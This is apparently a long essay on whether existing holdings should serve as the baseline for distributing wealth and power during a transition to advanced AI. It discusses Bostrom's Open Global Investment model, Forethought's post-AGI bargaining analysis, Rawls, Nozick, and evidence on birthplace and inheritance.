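They distinguish two things that could happen to wealth and power. Concentration means that income or influence becomes more unequally distributed, until in the extreme case one person, organisation or country owns everything. Permutation means that future wealth and influence become less correlated with present wealth and influence. If A has 60 and B has 20, a shift to 75 and 5 would be concentration, while a swap would be permutation and would leave the distribution exactly as unequal as before.

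Bostrom and colleagues do not predict either change. They argue only that extreme versions are more likely during a transition to advanced AI than in ordinary times, and they give four mechanisms:

1. AI replaces labour, so more income goes to the owners of capital, who are fewer and richer than people who earn wages. This concentrates income.
2. Whoever first builds superintelligent AI may gain such a lead that they can decide the future alone. This would concentrate power much further.
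3. Rapid and unpredictable change makes some people rich through luck or good positioning while it ruins other people's skills, investments and businesses. This causes permutation.
4. Automated policing and surveillance let a regime survive without the support of the public or of wider elites, so its members can keep more of the country's output for themselves.

A rich person could guard against permutation by owning a little of everything. But some of the best companies may be closed to outside investors, prices may move before anyone can rebalance a portfolio, and somebody who bets everything on one company may overtake the cautious investors. Permutation could be temporary. Bostrom and colleagues note that people can preserve capital and pass it on more easily than talent, so positions might become harder to change after the transition. Trammell and Patel later predicted this.

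From these possibilities they derive an aim they call continuity. The path to advanced AI should be continuous enough to maintain order and the stable institutions that people need to trade "behind the current veil of ignorance, including social safety nets". It should also "prevent concentration and permutation from being unnecessarily large".

Bostrom and colleagues say that people should want continuity to the extent that they expect such shifts to be bad, perhaps because they accept a social contract theory or because they expect to lose out. Someone who thinks the existing distribution is deeply unjust could accept all four mechanisms and still welcome some permutation of it.

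Concentration and permutation also threaten different people. Suppose one person in a group of ten holds 91 units and the other nine hold 1 each. If all ten drew lots for their positions, each would get 10 units on average. The rich person would expect to lose 81, while each of the others would have a one in ten chance of becoming rich and could not end up with less than 1. Bostrom and colleagues describe a lottery like this, and say that it would benefit the poor at the expense of elites if it caused no disruption. They add that people who want to help the poor usually prefer reducing inequality to having a few of the poor change places with the rich. Another sort of permutation works like an ordinary lottery, in which people with more tickets can expect to win more, so the poor gain nothing from it on average.

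Concentration, by contrast, is bad for nearly everyone's relative position. If a single company captured most of the world's income, workers and most of today's millionaires would both lose influence. People who all appeal to continuity can therefore disagree about what they most want to prevent, since a billionaire may fear permutation most, while a nurse has much more reason to fear concentration.

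Protecting existing holdings can work against continuity. The first mechanism, capital's growing share of income, works entirely within present property law. In the earlier example, A's share of the wealth rose from 75 percent to 93 percent because A saved more than B. A tax that held A's share at 75 percent would limit concentration more than leaving property law alone would. The owners in the legislature can cite the first half of the aim, about order, against the bill, but the second half may support it.

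### Insurance before anyone knows who will win

John Rawls asked which principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Bostrom and colleagues point out that part of this ignorance is now real, because nobody knows for certain who will build advanced AI, or when or where. An extra thousand dollars means less to a rich person than to a poor one, so most people would give up a small chance of enormous wealth for a secure share. Judging by what they know now, most of them would therefore be better off with an insurance-like scheme that redistributes some of the gains. The same reasoning applies to power, since most people would rather keep control of their own life than take a 10 percent chance of controlling ten lives and a 90 percent chance of controlling none.

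Some people, though, such as subsistence farmers, already know that they will not own the winning company, and they have nothing to offer the people who might. Private insurance would leave them out, so a scheme that covered them would need a separate justification, such as compensation for the risks that AI developers impose on them.

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, works through an agreement between the United States and China. Each country has 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to take nearly everything. The winner will have 10,000 units and the loser 1. Both countries care about the order of magnitude of what they get, so going from 10 units to 100 matters as much to them as going from 100 to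 1,000. A country with a probability p of winning then values the gamble as highly as a guaranteed

10,000^p × 1^(1−p) = 10,000^p units.

At even odds that comes to only 100 units, while an equal split would give each country 5,000. The same formula gives the least each side would accept as the odds shift.

| US chance of winning | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Left to bargain over |
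|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

As one side pulls ahead, the two sides have less to gain from a deal, and an equal split becomes impossible once the leader's chance of winning passes about 92 percent. Forethought concludes that rivals can only make such agreements early. This supports the earlier advice that B should bargain with A while a fight would still leave them equal.

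The result depends on how much each side dislikes risk. A ruler who valued every unit equally would value the even gamble at 5,000.5 units and reject the equal split. The 10 units that each country holds today don't affect the result, because the baseline for this bargain is what each side expects from the race. The agreement would therefore protect a country's present position only if its chances in the race happened to match it. A third country with no chance of winning would be left with whatever the other two chose to give it.

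Suppose the two sides agree to an equal split when each has an even chance of winning, and the United States later becomes 99 percent certain of winning. Breaking the agreement would then be worth 9,120 units to the United States, while keeping it would be worth only 5,000. Sanctions and a damaged reputation would hardly deter a country that is about to control everything. Such an agreement is therefore worth little unless some institution can still enforce it once the uncertainty is gone.

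Forethought discusses several ways to keep the two countries to an agreement. They could grow at the same pace and inspect each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their nuclear arms treaties, so that neither could win by breaking the agreement once. They could install AI systems that enforce the terms even against the government that built them, or jointly build an AI-controlled force to police the agreement. They could also sign for twenty years at a time, but whichever country was ahead at each renewal would demand better terms. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some mixture of these would work, though it admits that one side might build decisive technology in secret.

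Individuals can go to court to enforce an insurance contract, but the court might not help. If a government gave every citizen a certificate for part of the resources of space, those certificates could be worth far more than anything people own today, so an insurance contract between two citizens would have to pledge that future windfall. Courts in most common-law countries don't generally let people sign away income from a contract that doesn't exist yet, and nobody can deposit wealth they haven't received.

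Readers who replied to *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, the summary by Forethought and finm (2026), questioned whether people could write good terms so early. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested agreeing only on general principles and trusting wiser people to interpret them later. That would avoid some foolish bargains, but it would require even more trust in whoever interprets the principles. Michael Dickens objected that two governments able to cooperate this closely should first agree not to build superintelligence until they know how to make it safe.

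These insurance agreements are a good reason to keep courts and treaties working through the transition, but a much weaker reason to leave holdings where they are. The agreements pay out by taking something from the winner, so they would be worthless under institutions that never took anything from winners, however orderly those institutions were.

### Open Global Investment

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) is the most detailed proposal to rely on existing property for the sake of order. One or several companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people and governments all over the world, including those in rival countries, could buy shares in them. A country might be limited to, say, 20 percent of the shares. Bostrom says that the present situation roughly fits the model, so adopting it would partly mean resisting plans to nationalise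 AI.

Investors would need protection from expropriation, so governments would pledge, ideally in laws and treaties, not to seize the company or impose confiscatory taxes. The company could place data centres in several countries so that no single government could capture them all. Bostrom also considers remote switches that would shut the data centres down if enough foreign governments agreed that the host government had broken its promises.

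He gives three reasons. People already understand and enforce property rights, so these may hold up better than an institution invented for AGI. Wide ownership would give powerful people, including foreign rivals, a personal interest in protecting the arrangement, and would spread profits and influence further than a closed project. The plan is also feasible, because it suits AI companies, investors and governments better than the alternatives do.

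In a later version of the paper, Bostrom supports the first motive with historical examples. The United States promised Britain in 1943 and 1944 to keep cooperating on atomic energy after the war, then cut Britain off in 1946. In 1868 it guaranteed the Black Hills to the Sioux, then seized the land after prospectors found gold there. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law. But the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property without just compensation, and foreign shareholders can sue to enforce this.

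The contrast is real, but the examples also show that property rights may be very secure for investors with powerful friends and much less secure for everyone else. In 1980, the Supreme Court ruled that the government had taken the Black Hills illegally and awarded the Sioux about $100 million, a century late. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land. Bostrom also mentions the Japanese Americans who lost homes and businesses when the government interned them during the Second World War, although on paper they had the full protection of the Constitution.

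### Testing the Gini comparison

Bostrom argues that his model would also be fairer than a national project. The Gini coefficient of world wealth is about 0.89, and he estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership, since financial assets are more concentrated than wealth in general. If all American citizens owned a national project equally and nobody else owned any of it, its Gini coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96, because Americans are 4.2 percent of the world's population. By this measure, ownership of the project would be more unequal than ownership of shares.

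The surprising result depends on a gap of only 0.04 to 0.06, and the figure for shares is a guess that looks too low. Trammell and Patel put the Gini coefficient for shareholdings above 0.9 within the United States, where owning shares is unusually common. Worldwide, billions of people own none. If one person in five owned shares, and the Gini coefficient among owners were 0.8, the worldwide coefficient would be 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, the same as for the national project.

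Bostrom also assumes that the national project would share nothing abroad. If it paid 4 percent of its profits equally to everyone in the world, the Gini coefficient would fall to 0.92, and at 6 percent to 0.90. A small amount of foreign aid would therefore erase the difference in inequality between the national project and Bostrom's model. Taxes would reduce inequality under his model too, and he expects them to widen that model's advantage, but he notes that most tax on a company's profits normally goes to the country where it is incorporated.

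Similar Gini coefficients can also describe very different distributions. Under the national project, any 1 percent of humanity could own at most 24 percent of the total, because each American would have the same stake. The richest 1 percent of people already own almost half of the world's wealth, and would probably own an even larger share of the AI companies. More people would own something under Bostrom's model, but the richest would also own a much larger share than anyone could under the national project. Which difference matters more depends on whether the main worry is that some people would own nothing or that a few would own enough to control everyone else.

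Bostrom reasonably replies that equal ownership might give citizens equal control only on paper, since a secretive government project could escape democratic oversight. As vice president, Harry Truman did not know about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. But equal influence would exist only on paper in an open company too. In Bostrom's illustration, shares carry one, ten or a thousand votes, and founders could hold the last kind. If founders held 1 percent of the shares, each with a thousand votes, and every other share carried one vote, the founders would cast 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom says that votes should ideally be spread widely, but nothing in the model guarantees it.

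### People without savings and people who invested early

Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence per person, but says they would probably have less under the realistic alternatives, an American government project or a private company. He adds that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people who cannot afford them. That would help, but the governments of the poorest countries have the least money to invest.

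Giving shares away would not be enough either. In the 1990s, Russia gave all its citizens equal vouchers for a share of national wealth. According to Forethought, most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about stock markets, so they sold their vouchers for trivial sums and a few insiders became extremely rich. Forethought suggests limiting how much of a future claim anyone can trade away, perhaps to 10 percent. Such a limit would restrict what people can do with their property, so a wide distribution may require more than respect for ownership.

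People who invested early have an advantage over later buyers. The computer engineer Wei Dai, commenting on Bostrom's paper, wrote that he had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion because he thought another AI company would increase the danger to humanity. By August 2025 the company was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion. Dai objected that Bostrom's plan would legitimise a huge windfall for founders and early investors, who in his view had made the world less safe. Letting everyone buy shares would not undo that windfall, because later buyers pay a price that already reflects the company's expected success.

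Bostrom replies that early investors followed the rules of the economy through which people now cooperate, so the presumption should be that they keep what they have already gained. He would allow higher taxes, such as an extra 10 percent on incomes or capital gains above a trillion dollars, but not rates close to 100 percent. The presumption is reasonable, since people plan around the law they know. But taxing future profits isn't retroactive in the way that seizing past profits would be, and investors have always known that legislatures can change tax rates. The bill in the imagined legislature would fit the model if it were a general progressive tax, but a tax aimed only at AI companies might break the government's promise not to impose special punitive taxes on them.

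The protections could also outlast the reasons for them, so that a rule adopted to avoid fighting permanently preserves a distribution that nobody had defended as just. Bostrom means his model for the period before superintelligence, and hopes that people will later design something better with the help of AI advisers. But by then the data centres would be spread across many countries, and treaties and perhaps remote switches would protect shareholders against governments taking anything back. A legislature that discovered a serious injustice in the original ownership would have to overcome these protections to correct it. On Hume's account, the owners' title would also grow stronger each year.

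### What would show that redistribution causes conflict?

The whole defence depends on the empirical claim that departing from existing holdings is more dangerous than keeping them. Hume relied mostly on common sense and a few ancient examples. Scheidel's finding that large reductions in inequality have come from catastrophes gives him little support, because the disaster usually came first and destroyed or redistributed the wealth. That tells us little about whether a peaceful redistribution would start a war.

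Better evidence would come from comparing similar places where only some governments redistributed, and from studying each method of redistribution separately. After the Second World War, Japan's government bought about a third of the country's farmland from landlords, for payments that inflation soon made almost worthless, and sold it to tenants. The landlords did not revolt. In Zimbabwe, occupations of white-owned farms from 2000 onwards were often violent, and agricultural production collapsed. The comparison suggests that how a government redistributes may matter as much as how much it takes, but it doesn't prove that buying land by law keeps the peace, because Japan also had an occupying American army to discourage resistance.

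The evidence would also have to include violence by people harmed by the existing distribution. The Jamaican revolt of 1831 broke out because slaveholders had kept their holdings. Anyone who counts only conflicts that followed redistribution will conclude that keeping existing holdings is safe.

Some of Bostrom's claims are easier to test. If foreign shareholding makes rivals less eager to race, countries with large stakes in American AI companies should spend less on competing projects than similar countries without them. Bostrom says the share of profits and votes offered in his basic model would not, at present, make America's rivals give up their own efforts, though it might make them smaller or less urgent. He can imagine rivals stepping back if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing was extremely dangerous. Researchers could also check whether AI investment falls or moves abroad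 after a government announces higher taxes on it, and whether a clear limit on future taxes prevents this.

Past evidence may be a poor guide if machines do the policing. A government with reliable automated police could suppress resistance to a tax as easily as a revolt by the poor. It could keep order under any distribution, including an equal one, so fear of disorder would no longer be a reason to prefer the existing one.

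## The argument that the starting point is morally arbitrary

Suppose that everyone who owns machines when the AI transition begins came by them honestly. Many of them would still owe their position to luck. A child born in Boston to two engineers is far more likely to end up owning shares in an AI company than an equally clever child born in a village in Chad, and neither child did anything to bring this about. The argument from arbitrariness starts from cases like this:

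1. Nobody deserves the family, the country or the talents they were born with.
2. What people hold now depends heavily on these things.
3. Holdings that depend heavily on undeserved advantages have no special claim to be the baseline.
4. So existing holdings have no special claim to be the baseline.

Hardly anyone thinks that people deserve the circumstances they were born into. Economists have tried to measure how much people's holdings depend on those circumstances. Philosophers mostly argue about premise 3.

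### Rawls and the two lotteries

In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) considers a society with free markets, equal legal rights and careers open to anyone with the talent for them. If its markets work well, the result is efficient, meaning that nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. But many different results are efficient, and the one the market reaches depends on what people start with. Those starting points reflect generations of talent, schooling, social class and accident. Anyone who calls the result just must therefore defend the starting point too. Rawls thinks the most obvious injustice of such a society is that it lets people's shares depend on factors "so arbitrary from a moral point of view".

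A reformer might try to remove only the social luck, using good schools and limits on large fortunes to give equally able and motivated children the same prospects, whatever their parents' class. Rawls approves, but he thinks nobody can consistently stop there, because talent is also a matter of luck. If it is unfair for a woman to be poor because her parents were, it is hard to see why it would be fair for her to be poor because she was born with few talents the market rewards. Rawls adds that even the willingness to make an effort depends partly on a happy childhood.

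Rawls thinks it is neither just nor unjust that some people are born cleverer or richer, but that institutions can be unjust in how they deal with these differences. He doesn't conclude that society should hold talented people back. His difference principle allows inequalities of income and wealth only if they improve the prospects of the worst-off group. Surgeons may earn more than cleaners, for example, if the higher pay attracts people into surgery and poor patients benefit. In the imagined legislature, the owners would have to show that leaving their returns untaxed does more for people without machines than the tax would. They might be able to show this if the tax slowed investment so much that even its recipients ended up poorer.

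Rawls admits that his remarks about luck are not strictly an argument for this principle. He derives it from what people would choose behind the veil of ignorance, and uses the two lotteries to make that choice seem less extreme. He rejects a rule that permits only Pareto improvements, because it could preserve serfdom, which can be efficient since abolishing it may hurt the landowners. Where institutions are unjust, his principles require changes that leave some of the better off with less.

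Rawls also refuses to let bargaining power set the starting point. In 1955 the philosopher Richard Braithwaite used game theory to divide playing time between two musicians who disturb each other, Luke, a pianist, and Matthew, a trumpeter. Luke prefers silence to both playing at once, and Matthew prefers the reverse. Matthew can therefore threaten to play regardless, so Braithwaite's method gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls changes the example so that Luke is a violinist and Matthew is a jazz drummer who doesn't care whether anyone else is playing. The same method then lets the drummer play whenever he likes. Rawls says that something has gone wrong, and that the method lacks a morally acceptable starting point.

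The objection applies directly to Buchanan's natural distribution, which depends on what people could do to each other in a fight. Gauthier's corrected baseline removes the effects of threats but not of luck. In the earlier example, A still starts one unit ahead of B, perhaps because A had better soil or was stronger. Rawls would want a justification for that lead too.

### How much depends on birthplace

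Rawls meant the difference principle for a single society and declined to extend it to the whole world. But for most people, the country they were born in matters at least as much as their class. To estimate how much it matters, the economist Branko Milanovic, in *Global Inequality of Opportunity* (2015), used household surveys from 118 countries, conducted in or near 2008 and covering 94 percent of the world's people. He divided each country's population into 100 groups from poorest to richest and tested how well facts about the country alone could predict each group's average income.

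A country's output per person and its Gini coefficient together accounted for 66 percent of the variation in incomes, measured on a logarithmic scale, or 61 percent when countries were weighted by population. Replacing output with average years of schooling gave 48 percent unweighted and 53 percent weighted. Giving each country its own average instead gave 73 percent unweighted and 66 percent weighted. Since about 97 percent of people live in the country where they were born, country of residence is nearly the same as country of birth. Only about 40 percent of Chinese people at the time had higher incomes than the poorest 1 percent of Germans.

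Milanovic calls his result a lower bound on the role of circumstances, because it leaves out sex, race and parents' income. But the calculation compares different people, so it cannot show what one person would earn in another country. Workers who move from a poor country to a rich one do often earn several times as much for similar work, which suggests that much of the income gap between countries comes from where people work.

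Other estimates vary widely. Milanovic's *The three eras of global inequality, 1820–2020* (2024) found that differences between countries' average incomes made up 81 percent of world income inequality in 1988 and 55 percent in 2018, using an index that splits exactly into inequality between countries and inequality within them. The World Inequality Report's *Global inequality from 1820 to now* (2021) put the share at about 30 percent in 2020. It counts all pre-tax national income, including top incomes that household surveys tend to miss, so inequality within countries looks larger. *The present and future of global inequality* (Crespo Cuaresma, Kharas and Suman, 2026) estimates that differences between countries made up about 70 percent of consumption inequality in 2000 and projects that this share will fall below half by the mid-2030s.

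In all three series, birthplace explains a smaller share of the world's income inequality than it used to. Even by the lowest estimate, it still explains nearly a third, and much of the rest reflects the families and talents people were born with.

### How much wealth is inherited

Income is only a rough guide to wealth. *On the Share of Inheritance in Aggregate Wealth* (Alvaredo, Garbinti and Piketty, 2017) estimates the inherited share of private wealth from 1900 to 2010. In France, Britain, Germany and Sweden, the share was 70 to 80 percent until 1910. After two world wars and the Depression, it fell to 30 to 40 percent in the period from 1950 to 1980, then rose to 50 to 60 percent by about 2010. The United States seems to have followed a similar pattern with smaller changes, but the recent American data are poor.

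Estimates of this kind depend heavily on definitions. Franco Modigliani put the inherited share of American wealth at 20 to 30 percent, while Laurence Kotlikoff and Lawrence Summers put it at 80 percent using the same data, according to a Banque de France blog post. They disagreed mainly about whether to count the returns on an inheritance as inherited. Suppose a woman inherits 100, leaves it invested until it has grown to 300, and saves another 100 from her wages. A quarter of her 400 is inherited if we count only the original bequest, and three quarters if we also count the returns.

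This is partly a moral disagreement about whether the extra 200 came from her parents or from her decision to save. High returns would make the disagreement far more important. At 30 percent a year, the 100 she inherited would grow to about 19,000 in twenty years. Her inheritance would then make up less than 1 percent of her wealth if only the original 100 counts, and more than 99 percent if the returns on it count too.

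Inheritance seems to matter less in Norwegian data. *The (Un)Importance of Inheritance* (Black, Devereux and colleagues, 2025) used records for Norway's whole population to compare gifts and inheritances with everything people received, including wages and government payments. According to *The limited role of inheritance in wealth inequality*, a summary by the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), inheritances and gifts made up only 2 to 5 percent of lifetime resources for the vast majority, though more for people whose parents were among the richest 0.1 percent. This is compatible with the European figures because people spend most of their wages, so wages can make up most of what they receive without making up most of what they own. If AI replaced most paid work, wages, the largest item in the Norwegian total, would shrink or disappear.

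Inheritance can even reduce relative inequality, because a modest bequest may double the wealth of somebody who had little but add only slightly to a millionaire's. Using surveys from six rich countries, Morelli, Nolan and colleagues (2025) found that a small increase in the number of people who inherit generally narrows wealth inequality. Van Langenhove (2026), summarising research on wealth transfers, reports that they also found that large transfers widen it. But premise 2 is about where holdings come from, not how unequal they are, and a modest bequest is no more deserved than a large one.

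The figures on inheritance apply less well to the founders of AI companies, since many of them made their own fortunes. Their luck came more from talent, education and being in the right place when the technology began to work, and nobody has a good way to measure how much of a founder's fortune that luck explains. Premise 2 is therefore well supported for most of the world's wealth but more speculative for some of the largest new fortunes.

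### Property as a creation of law

Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel attack the existing distribution without appealing to luck. In *The Myth of Ownership* (2002), they argue that markets depend on government and government depends on taxes. What a company earns before tax depends on contract law, patents, courts, police and a stable currency, all of which taxes help pay for. Nobody could have earned the same income in a world without taxes, so pre-tax income isn't what people would have kept if the state had left them alone. On this view, people own whatever the legal system, including its taxes, leaves them. They conclude that we have to judge a tax by whether the whole system of property and taxes is just, rather than by how much the tax takes from what people already own.

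Suppose a robotics firm makes a profit of 100 and pays 40 in tax. Its owners may say that the state took 40 of their 100. Murphy and Nagel would reply that the law never gave them full title to more than 60. But if the legislature now raises the tax to 70, the owners have a different complaint. They built the firm expecting to keep 60 and will keep only 30. Rawls takes such complaints seriously because he thinks people who did what a just system promised to reward are entitled to the reward. But he adds that these entitlements cannot settle how to design the system.

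A defender of natural property rights can object that taxpayers also fund the courts and police that enforce the law against assault, and this doesn't show that people's claim not to be beaten comes from legislation. Property law may likewise protect claims that people already had. Murphy and Nagel need a further argument against Locke and Nozick, because the cost of running courts doesn't show that property claims depend on law.

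The argument that law creates holdings works better for some holdings than for others. A man who builds a hut in the forest plausibly has some claim to it before there is any law. This is much less plausible for a patent or a share in a limited liability company, because these consist of legal rules about what other people may do. Most wealth at the AI transition will probably be of this second kind. But if law creates holdings, it also creates pensions and welfare payments, so the argument removes the owners' baseline without providing one for supporters of the tax.

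### Which day counts?

Protecting an existing distribution requires choosing a date. In March 2025 Anthropic announced that investors had valued it at $61.5 billion. In September it announced a valuation of $183 billion, including $13 billion of new investment. If someone owned 1 percent of the company in March and kept her shares, their value rose from $615 million to about $1.7 billion in six months. A policy that guaranteed her wealth in dollars would protect nearly three times as much if it used the later date. An engineer who joined in June and received shares would have had none to protect in March.

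Over longer periods, the choice of date affects whole countries. Milanovic calculates that the median city dweller in China rose from about the 50th percentile of world incomes in 1988 to about the 70th in 2018, and the median rural resident from the 15th to the 43rd. A rule that fixed each country's share of world income in 1988 would have prevented most of that rise. The same rule adopted in 2018 would have protected China's gains and blocked India from making similar ones.

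The starting date matters too much to be defended just by saying that every rule needs a cut-off. The voting age is somewhat arbitrary too, but moving it by six months would change little, whereas the value of one AI company changed threefold in six months. No official will announce that the AI transition has begun, so whoever chooses the date will partly choose the winners. If a government announces the date in advance, everyone has a reason to grab what they can before then.

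The objection that the date is arbitrary applies mainly to plans that would freeze the shares held on a particular day. Nozick and Buchanan can avoid much of it. Nozick traces each title through time, so he needs no official date, and Buchanan starts from whatever exists when people come to negotiate. Rawls designed his veil of ignorance partly to exclude accidents of timing. People behind it don't know which generation they belong to, so they should choose the same principles whenever they consider the matter.

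### Can people be entitled to what they did not deserve?

Nozick thought Rawls confused being entitled to something with deserving it. People with two healthy eyes did nothing to deserve them, but almost nobody thinks the state may therefore take one and give it to someone born blind. People also have claims to gifts, lottery winnings and the affection of their friends, often without deserving any of them.

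Nozick also defended desert, writing that its foundations need not themselves be deserved "all the way down". A violinist can deserve applause for a fine performance although she did nothing to deserve her musical ear. If people could deserve things only when they also deserved whatever made those things possible, nobody could deserve anything, because every life begins with things that nobody chose. He also complained that Rawls leaves out people's choices. Two sisters with the same gifts and the same parents may use those gifts very differently, and attributing all their achievements to outside causes is hard to reconcile with the dignity that Rawls wants to give people.

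Nozick is right that undeserved advantages don't automatically cancel a claim, so premise 3 is too strong. But Rawls had already accepted part of this point. He says people have a right to their own talents, which his first principle protects along with the integrity of the person. He denies that talented people have a right to rules under which their talents earn as much as possible. The violinist may deserve her applause, but whether she should receive ten million dollars depends on copyright, taxes and how many people can afford tickets.

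The example of the eyes also has little bearing on a data centre, which is not part of anybody's body. To defend its owners, Nozick has to appeal to the history of their titles, which few owners can trace. Likewise, an heir can be entitled to a fortune she does not deserve, but only if her father was entitled to it.

Nozick's other reply is that arbitrariness counts equally against every distribution. If A doesn't deserve 60 units, B doesn't deserve 40 either. Nobody did anything to deserve even being born, since, as Nozick points out, the sperm from which each person developed was no more deserving than the millions that failed. It is then unclear why equal shares should need no justification when every departure from them does. If all claims based on luck are void, the legislature seems to have no more reason to pass the tax than to reject it.

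### Equal division as the default

Egalitarians can answer that equal shares don't have to be deserved, because equal division is the default when nobody has a special claim. Suppose two strangers on a beach see a crate of food wash ashore at the same moment. Neither of them packed it or lost it, and they are equally hungry. Splitting it equally seems fair because any reason one of them could give for taking more, the other could give too.

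The veil of ignorance puts everyone in a similar position. Rawls argues that nobody behind it can expect more than an equal share or has a reason to accept less, so they begin with equality. They then allow inequalities that make everyone better off than equality would, which gives a kind of veto to those who gain least. The table compares that veto with the one people would have under a unanimity rule starting from 60 and 20.

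| Proposal | A | B | If A has 60 and B has 20 | If each has 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 40 | 40 | A refuses | No change |
| Moderate inequality | 65 | 45 | Both accept | Both accept |
| Large inequality | 75 | 35 | Both accept | B refuses |

The idea of an equal starting point is much older than Rawls. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, John Locke held that a constitution is legitimate only if people could have agreed to it from a position of equal right. But he meant equality of rights, and he accepted very unequal possessions.

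The crate example is also unusually simple. If one stranger had swum out and dragged the crate ashore, she could give a reason for getting a larger share. People at the AI transition will have worked, saved and taken risks to very different degrees, so the case for equal division applies only to what remains after such claims are met. The evidence on birthplace and inheritance suggests that this remainder is large, but doesn't establish how large it is.

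Even if wealth is to be divided equally, we need to know who shares it. According to the 2026 edition of the World Inequality Report's *Global Economic Inequality*, the average adult in North America and Oceania owns 338 percent of the world's average wealth, and the average adult in Sub-Saharan Africa owns 20 percent. If each region divided its wealth equally among its own adults, an adult in North America and Oceania would still have about 17 times as much as one in Sub-Saharan Africa. If all wealth were divided equally among the world's adults, the average adult in North America and Oceania would lose about 70 percent of their wealth.

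This is awkward for supporters of the tax in the imagined legislature. If they say that the owners were merely lucky, a farmer in Chad can say the same about the supporters. They might reply that people who live under the same laws owe each other more than they owe foreigners. That may be true, but it gives weight to citizenship, which most people acquired by birth.

They must also decide whether to divide wealth once or repeatedly. If A and B started with equal wealth but each earned and saved at the rates in the earlier example, A would have about 81 percent of the total after twenty years. Dividing it again would take away some of what A gained by saving, but not doing so would let A's and B's children start with very unequal wealth.

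Equalizing the starting point also requires deciding what to make equal. Two people with the same income are not equally well off if one spends half of it on medical treatment. Equal shares in a company don't stay equal if poor people have to sell theirs, as many Russians did with their vouchers in the 1990s. Rawls puts equal basic liberties first and would not normally let people trade them for income, so he would reject a society that paid everyone generously but let only shareholders vote. Full automation would make incomes easier to equalize. Today, people with equal capital would still earn different wages, but if nearly all income came from capital, their incomes would be nearly equal, although their needs would still differ.

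Luck cannot settle any of these choices. Under the argument from arbitrariness, the owners can no longer defend their position by saying they deserve it, since so much depended on birth, but they could still appeal to a just history, agreement or order. The supporters of the tax must also meet Munger and Vanberg's demand for a standard of legitimacy, so they need a further premise to justify replacing the existing distribution. They might hold that everyone has an equal claim to whatever nobody has a special claim to, or that the worst off should come first. Those premises would support different taxes, but either would give the farmer in Chad a claim unless it were limited to citizens.

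## Whether old wrongs still undermine present holdings

The charge of historical injustice is that what many families, companies and states now hold descends from theft, conquest, slavery or fraud. This differs from the complaint about luck, since an heir may have done nothing to deserve a fortune that her family acquired honestly. The two objections also favour different people. Suppose two families are equally poor, one because a neighbour stole its farm three generations ago and the other because it never had a farm. Someone who objects only to luck will treat them alike, but someone who objects to the theft will think the first family has a claim that the second lacks, even if the first family later becomes rich.

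Buchanan could set most old wrongs aside because he cared only about their present effects, and Hume could because he thought titles grow stronger over time. A follower of Nozick cannot, because Nozick's theory makes every title depend on its history, but Nozick left open how far back to go in correcting past wrongs. Philosophers and economists have since offered several reasons why a claim based on an old wrong might shrink or disappear.

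### Sher on what descendants would have had

Hardly anyone thinks the heirs of the Normans owe money to the heirs of the English conquered in 1066. The philosopher George Sher asked why in *Ancient Wrongs and Modern Rights* (1981). He did not think time alone could cancel a claim, so he looked for something that usually changes as time passes.

Sher starts from the common view that compensation should put the victim where he would have been without the wrong. In his example, a law school discriminates against a promising student and rejects him. The student could get into another school the following year, but he is too discouraged to apply. Without the discrimination, he would have become a prominent lawyer with a high income. Sher thinks the student deserves some compensation, but not that whole income. He would have earned much of it through work he never did, and he lost some of it by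 not applying again.

Both reasons usually become stronger over generations. What a victim's descendants would have had without the wrong depends more and more on what they would have done with their opportunities. Because they didn't actually do those things, they have a right to less and less of it.

This argument is persuasive about salaries but less so about assets. If someone stole shares or farmland that a family could have rented out, the family would have received the income with little work. After full automation, nearly all income would come from assets in this way. Sher's second reason also depends on the victims having had a fair chance to recover. Many people freed from slavery in the American South tried to buy land and start businesses, and local governments and mobs often stopped them. Sher later added that when nobody compensates the parents, their children suffer a separate,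 more recent wrong. On that view, if each generation goes uncompensated, a claim can last much longer than his earlier argument suggests.

### A hundred dollars lost in 1860

Even if a claim survives, somebody has to decide how large it is now. The table shows what $100 lost in 1860 comes to after 166 years of compound interest, ignoring inflation.

| Yearly rate | Value in 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1% | $520 |
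| 3% | $13,500 |
| 5% | $329,000 |

The choice of rate matters far more than any likely error in the original $100. If national wealth grew by 3 percent a year over the same period, a claim growing at 3 percent would remain the same share of it. If the claim grew by 5 percent a year instead, a theft of 1 percent of the nation's wealth would have become a claim to 24 percent of it, and a theft of 5 percent a claim to more than all of it. James Marketti, using 6 percent, put the debt for American slavery at over $53 trillion in 1983, about fifteen times what the country produced that year.

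In *Discounting and Restitution*, the economist Tyler Cowen (1997) looks for the correct discount rate for restitution. He says a court might try to compensate for the original victims' loss, with something extra for the wait, or to give the victims' descendants what the descendants would have received if nobody had stolen anything.

The trouble with the first aim is that no living person has been waiting since 1860. Interest rates reflect what living people demand for putting off spending within their own lives. If a court counts only the years that a living claimant has waited, a thirty-year-old gets thirty years of interest. But suppose a victim waits sixty years and dies the day before the award, leaving everything to his baby daughter. She gets almost no interest, although she would have inherited sixty years of it if he had lived another day. Counting the wishes of the dead is stranger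 still, because the less the victims cared about their descendants, the more those descendants would have to receive for the victims to regard the loss as made good. Cowen allows that a tribe might have been waiting as a group, but no market shows what interest rate a tribe would want.

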